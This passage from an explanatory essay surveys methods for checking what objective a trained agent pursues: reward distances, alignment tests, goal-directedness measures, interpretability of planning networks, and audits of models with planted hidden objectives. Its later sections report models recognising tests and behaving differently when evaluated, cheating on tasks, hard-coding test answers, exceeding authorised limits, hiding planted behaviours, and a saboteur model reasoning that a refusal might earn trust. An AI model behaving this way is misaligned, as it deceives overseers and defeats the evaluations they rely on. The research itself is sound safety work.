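Suppose fetching the parcel adds 1 to the reward, and a coin flip that the robot can't influence adds or subtracts 1,000 at every step. A second reward has the same coin flips but subtracts 1 for the parcel. The shared coin flips make the two rewards almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is below 0.001, but they rank every pair of policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large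 regret.

Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC. It also has three steps:

1. Average each reward over the possible next states, which removes the coin flips, and cancel any shaping. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, calculate its expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and use

$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

2. Divide each result by its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of its squares.
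3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For example, if the fixed policy is "always go east", the parcel and corridor rewards from the three-room building both become −0.09 for going west from the hall, −0.19 for going west from the corridor, and 0 for going east from either. The distance between them is zero, which is right for that building.

In the building with the locked door, only the hall matters. With "go west" as the fixed policy, the parcel reward becomes 0 for going west and −0.1 for pushing at the door, while the corridor reward becomes 0 and +0.9. After the second step, pushing at the door scores −1 under the parcel reward and +1 under the corridor reward, so the distance is 2, the largest possible. An engineer therefore has to calculate the distance for the environment where the robot will work.

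Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC limits regret from both sides. Let $J_1$ be the return under the true reward and $d$ the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards. If policy $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d,$$

where $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Replacing $U$ with a smaller positive constant gives a lower limit, and for any two rewards there is a pair of policies that loses at least that much. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. The upper limit holds for any two policies, so it also covers an agent that training has only partly optimised.

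Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and a comparable version of STARC had 0.86. Estimating STARC in larger environments is harder. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but errors this large make the limit on regret useless.

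### The missing true reward

An engineer needs the true reward to use EPIC or STARC as a guarantee, and anyone who has the true reward can train the agent on it directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for datasets that include true rewards. Such datasets help show which learning methods tend to work, but a method's general success is only indirect evidence about a particular robot.

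Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. This could catch a fault in one method but, like agreement between random seeds, it can't rule out that all the methods learned the same wrong reward.

Even when the true reward is known, the EPIC distance between it and a learned reward can be misleading. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions absent from their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A large distance may then reflect situations that could never occur.

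### A driving test for agents

A tester who knows the intended reward may be able to check an agent with a few well-chosen questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test. They call an agent exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward from every state.

They prove that a short test can certify this under three conditions:

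- The agent is *rational*, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under some reward.
- That reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features.
- The agent truthfully answers questions about its reward, or about which of two trajectories it prefers.

For every state, the tester compares the human's best action with each worse one. Each comparison gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. The tester discards the many inequalities that follow from others and asks only enough questions to check the rest.

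In the parcel example, suppose the human's reward is 1 for the parcel and 0 for the corner, and the agent's unknown weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$. A run again ends at either place. Two questions are enough:

1. With the parcel in the north-east corner, does the robot prefer fetching it to wandering forever? A yes means that $w_1 + w_2 > 0$.
2. With the robot next to the north-east corner and the parcel in the south-west corner, does it prefer the seven-move run to the parcel over the one-move run to the corner? A yes means that $0.53\,w_1 > w_2$.

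A rational robot that answers yes to both will go for the parcel from every starting cell in every layout. The second situation is the most tempting on the grid, because the corner is as close as possible and the parcel as far away as possible. A robot with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would pass an easier test, since it goes to the parcel from the centre when the parcel is at the west wall. But it fails the second question, because it values the distant parcel at 0.32 and the corner at 0.4.

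The certificate guarantees nothing if the robot isn't rational. A clone might have memorised the right answers to both questions and still go to the corner from the centre, because no single reward determines its behaviour across states. Watching its actions instead doesn't solve the problem, as a robot that moves at random makes a correct first move in the second situation half the time. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can certify an arbitrary policy as exactly aligned, since an unreliable one can always pass by luck.

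Missing features can also make the test unreliable. For a robot that seeks brown boxes, like the one described earlier, the answer to both questions would be yes if every parcel in the test was a brown box.

When the human can't write down a reward, Brown and colleagues estimate it from the human's preferences and build the test from those preferences. In a simulated driving task with computer-generated preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

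### What each method takes for granted

The methods depend on different information:

| Method | Intended reward | Demonstrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior limit on regret | Unknown, but built from listed features | Makes mistakes in the assumed pattern | Any policy |
| STARC distance | Known | Not needed | Has a learned reward that guides its choice of policy |
| Alignment test | Known, or estimated from preferences | Not needed | Rational, with the same features as the tester |

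For a cloned agent, the posterior limit is the most useful of these, because it applies to any policy. A clone has no explicit reward to compare with the true one, and there may be no reason to think it is rational. An engineer could infer a reward from the clone's behaviour, but different rewards can explain the same actions. But the posterior limit requires much stronger assumptions about people, and a wrong model of their errors can make the limit too low.

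### Bayesian inference for language models

Most of these results come from small environments where a computer can quickly find the best policy for each sampled reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a way to infer a posterior over rewards in higher-dimensional tasks. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) develops a reward model for language models that updates its posterior over rewards from a few examples.

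In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the objective a language model was trained on. They used reinforcement learning to make models with up to 8 billion parameters less toxic, then paired each fine-tuned model's text with the original model's text for the same prompt. From these pairs they inferred a posterior over rewards, treating the fine-tuned model's text as preferred. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned model's text had the higher inferred reward in 77% of pairs.

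The spread of the posterior helped identify unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, ranking outputs by the variance of the inferred reward placed an affected output above an unaffected one 86–88% of the time. A toxicity classifier did so 55–58% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Bou and colleagues also used the average inferred reward to train the original 1-billion-parameter model. The reward inferred after the first of five rounds of data produced a model that avoided toxicity by writing useless fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Bou and colleagues attribute the early failure to a posterior that was still too wide. That is plausible, but the later rewards were also inferred from more data, so the improvement may have come from more accurate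 averages instead.

The posterior narrowed greatly over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the data were resolving the ambiguity. This is weak evidence, because their approximation treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent. Suppose the data fix the sum of the parcel and corner weights to within 0.01 but leave their difference uncertain by 1. The true uncertainty in each weight is about 0.5, but this kind of approximation would give about 0.01, and so would greatly understate the uncertainty in the difference.

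Bou and colleagues measure uncertainty about the reward but do not bound regret. To bound the 95th percentile of regret with 95% confidence, they would need to sample at least 59 rewards and find the best policy under each one. For a language model, that could mean a separate training run for each reward.

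## What behaviour can show about a learned objective

Behaviour cloning only trains an agent to predict actions, so a cloned agent may have no objective, and it is not obvious what having one would mean.

Behaviour can show that a goal predicts what an agent does in the tested situations, and it gives some reason to expect the same in similar ones. This evidence is weaker when the agent can recognise a test. Examining the agent's internals can help, but the clearest results so far come from small networks and from models in which researchers planted the objective.

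### A summary, a mechanism or neither

On one view, an objective is a useful summary of behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. By this standard, the parcel robot's goal is the parcel if we can predict its moves by assuming it will take a short route there, however its software works. Brown and Young's maze agents had objectives in this sense, since a list of scores predicted most of their choices.

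On another view, an objective is something inside the agent that causes its behaviour. For example, the robot might store the parcel's location and work out a route to it. If so, changing the stored location should send the robot somewhere else.

A cloned policy might also have no objective in either sense. For example, a robot could contain only a table, with a good move for each of the 24 recorded states and a random move for every other state. In the usual layout it would look just like a robot seeking the parcel, but the table contains nothing about parcels, corners or routes. If someone moved the parcel, the robot would wander. The question of whether it had been heading for the parcel or the corner would have no answer. Neural networks are not tables, but a clone could still pursue a goal in some situations and follow habits in others.

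*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind both the behavioural and the internal approach and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right about whether a system truly has a goal. But there is an answer to the teachers' narrower question of whether some goal predicts what the agent will do in the situations they care about.

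### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy of an imperfect agent pursuing the goal, $\beta$ is how reliably it does so, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With the best choice of $\beta$, $\pi_\beta$ matches that rate and has an average log probability of −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions,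 and so would one that always went away from it, because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

The score depends on the environment in which the agent acts. Suppose a robot at a junction always turns east. If the parcel is always to the east, "go to the parcel" and "go east" both score 0.69. If the parcel is to the west half the time, "go to the parcel" scores 0 and "go east" still scores 0.69. The score can therefore distinguish the two goals only if the parcel is sometimes to the west.

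An agent's score on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends on which goals the engineer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text would reveal little. An agent can also score low because it is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal, so a low score does not show that the agent has none.

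### Policies that the tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish about an agent that may be able to detect them. The argument uses four definitions:

- An *evaluation regime* $E$ is a finite testing procedure. It produces only a limited set of interaction histories, $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- A *hypothesis* $\theta$ specifies how the agent would behave in every possible history, perhaps because of its objective. Its policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $h$ is the history so far.
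- The signal $z$ is any information available to the agent that correlates with testing, such as the wording of a prompt. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal. It doesn't have to understand what a test is.
- Two hypotheses are *behaviourally equivalent* under $E$ if they give every possible set of test results the same probability.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees behaviour only in $\mathcal{H}_E$, that some of the possible policies depend on $z$, and that at least two hypotheses produce the same behaviour in $\mathcal{H}_E$ but different behaviour elsewhere. Therefore, no test in the regime can show which of those hypotheses is true.

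The probability of a test history depends on the tester's inputs and the agent's actions, averaged over the signals the agent might receive during testing. The tester chooses inputs by the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by assumption the actions have the same probabilities, so each test history also has the same probability under both. Repeating the tests only produces more data from the same distribution.

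Passing a behavioural test shows only that the agent has one of the policies that would pass it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are always present in tests but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in tests and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in tests and 48% in use.

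Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow one policy when told it was in a test and another when told it was in use. It followed the right policy every time when this information was worded as in training, but only 15.9% of the time when it was paraphrased.

### Is this just the problem of induction?

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that two hypotheses agree in the tests and differ elsewhere. The proof doesn't require test awareness. For example, the parcel-seeking and corner-seeking robots satisfy the assumption when every test has the parcel in the north-east corner. Any finite set of observations fits many theories, yet scientists still make good predictions, so the theorem alone is only a weak reason to distrust tests. It matters more whether the usual ways of choosing between theories also work for trained agents.

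One of these is simplicity. "Go to the parcel" is simpler than "go to the parcel in tests and to the corner otherwise", so we might expect training to favour it. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to give Llama a conditional policy. This shows that training can produce such a policy when the examples require it, which is weak evidence that training will produce one when they don't.

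A bigger problem is that the simplest policy may not be the intended one. "Go to the corner" is about as simple as "go to the parcel", and Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't even distinguish a person's goal from its opposite. A simple objective can also produce conditional behaviour. An agent whose goal is to get good marks would behave well whenever someone was marking it, without a separate rule about tests.

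Knowing how an agent was trained can help engineers decide which alternative objectives to take seriously, though it may not let them rule those alternatives out. If the demonstrators behaved the same way whether or not anyone was checking, a clone is unlikely to learn to behave differently when checked. But suppose that drivers stop fully when an examiner is in the car and roll through stop signs otherwise. A clone trained on both kinds of recording, with the examiner visible, would probably do the same, and would then pass any stop-sign test with an examiner in the car. Feedback can teach the same distinction if graders penalise only the misbehaviour they notice.

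Varied tests are the best remedy, and they can work without any assumption about simplicity. If an agent doesn't fail in any of 3,000 situations drawn at random from real use, the earlier limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate holds whatever policy it follows. That limit may be all the teachers need, even though it doesn't identify the agent's objective.

However, the guarantee requires the agent to act the same way in a test as it would in the same situation outside one. An agent that recognises tests may act differently in them, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Test awareness therefore makes the ordinary problem of induction worse, because it undermines the remedy that depends least on assumptions about the agent.

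Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much worse the agent can behave in real use than in tests. If $I$ is the information the signal carries about whether the agent is in a test, and tests are as common as real use, then the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If the signal is right 55% of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If it is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. Tests are therefore more informative when they are harder to recognise, but even a 10-point difference would be far too large if the behaviour were a dangerous failure.

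### How often models recognise tests

Most of the current evidence comes from language models. Researchers count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, ask it directly whether it is in one, or look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. These methods can produce very different results.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. When testers asked after the interaction, the detection rate was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for its successor, Opus 4.6, but the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports very few mentions in its test environments, and warns that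 such mentions give only a lower bound on awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each, a simple classifier trained on that activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the model, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

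Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be rising. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and that readers need this information to judge how far to trust the audit. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour.

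An experimenter can measure the effect by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model is told about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days, on one task, and calls the result tentative. The line may also have worked partly by hinting that cheating was unwelcome.

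Good test results are harder to interpret if a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned either to respect limits or to recognise this sort of test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that in a test with a planted illicit shortcut, Astra never took the shortcut but reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

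Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's results on a set of extreme scenarios, such as opportunities for blackmail. In its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the model had often identified the scenarios as tests in its output. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

### A goal inside a maze-solving network

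Two policies that act identically in every test may still compute their actions differently, so an engineer may be able to tell them apart by examining the computation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network that controlled one of Langosco and colleagues' simulated mice. When the cheese was away from its usual corner, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

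The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

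They then examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a grid of values that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere.

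This is good evidence that the channels help to steer the mouse, but they don't make up its whole goal. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find. The channels also don't show when the mouse will go for the cheese rather than the corner. In general, finding that an agent represents an object is not enough to establish its goal, since a robot that avoided parcels would also have to keep track of them.

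### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide what it does. They looked for each of these in turn:

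1. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, how the agent would next step onto that square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.
2. They watched the routes form. The network extended them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes replaced a route that would not work. The routes also improved when the agent had to wait for five steps before moving.
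3. They edited the network's activity so that it represented a longer route than the one the agent would normally take. Edits to the final layer made the agent walk the longer way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

Other studies of Sokoban networks fit these results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism, including how the network removes the last few steps of a bad route so that an alternative can replace it.

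These agents clearly do more than follow a table of habits. A readable plan would also be useful for safety, because an engineer could see where an agent was heading before it got there. But a plan doesn't necessarily show what the agent's goal is. If the parcel robot formed plans like these, its plan in the usual layout would end in the north-east corner whether its goal was the parcel or the corner. To find out which, the engineer would still have to move the parcel, but could then read the new plan without letting the robot act on it.

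The maze and Sokoban agents learned by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, and the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. The results therefore don't show whether an agent trained to imitate human behaviour would contain similar goals or plans.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Knowing what to look for is much harder in a language model, so researchers plant an objective or habit in a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know what was planted can find it.

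In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the target continue many different pieces of raw text.

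Behaviours learned from demonstrations were harder to find than those learned from documents describing them. When models were trained on demonstrations and also given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the success rate for finding the behaviour averaged 22.2%. On these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing. The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. An internal tool pointed to features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about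 puzzles and code.

These rates may not apply to real audits. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. But a more capable investigator might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found a model's hidden objective in an earlier exercise.

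Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude on examples of sabotage against Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model, correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall scores and summaries obscured this evidence.

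In one conversation, a saboteur model refused an unauthorised request to release another model, as its developers would have wanted. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might build trust if the request was a test. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aims or recognise tests, so the audit's success doesn't show that it would catch a model that did either.

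*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes validation as the remaining difficulty, since auditors need a way to know whether they have found everything. Planted objectives help because researchers know the right answer and can measure how often a method finds it. Nobody knows whether a new model's objective, if it has one, resembles those the method was able to find.
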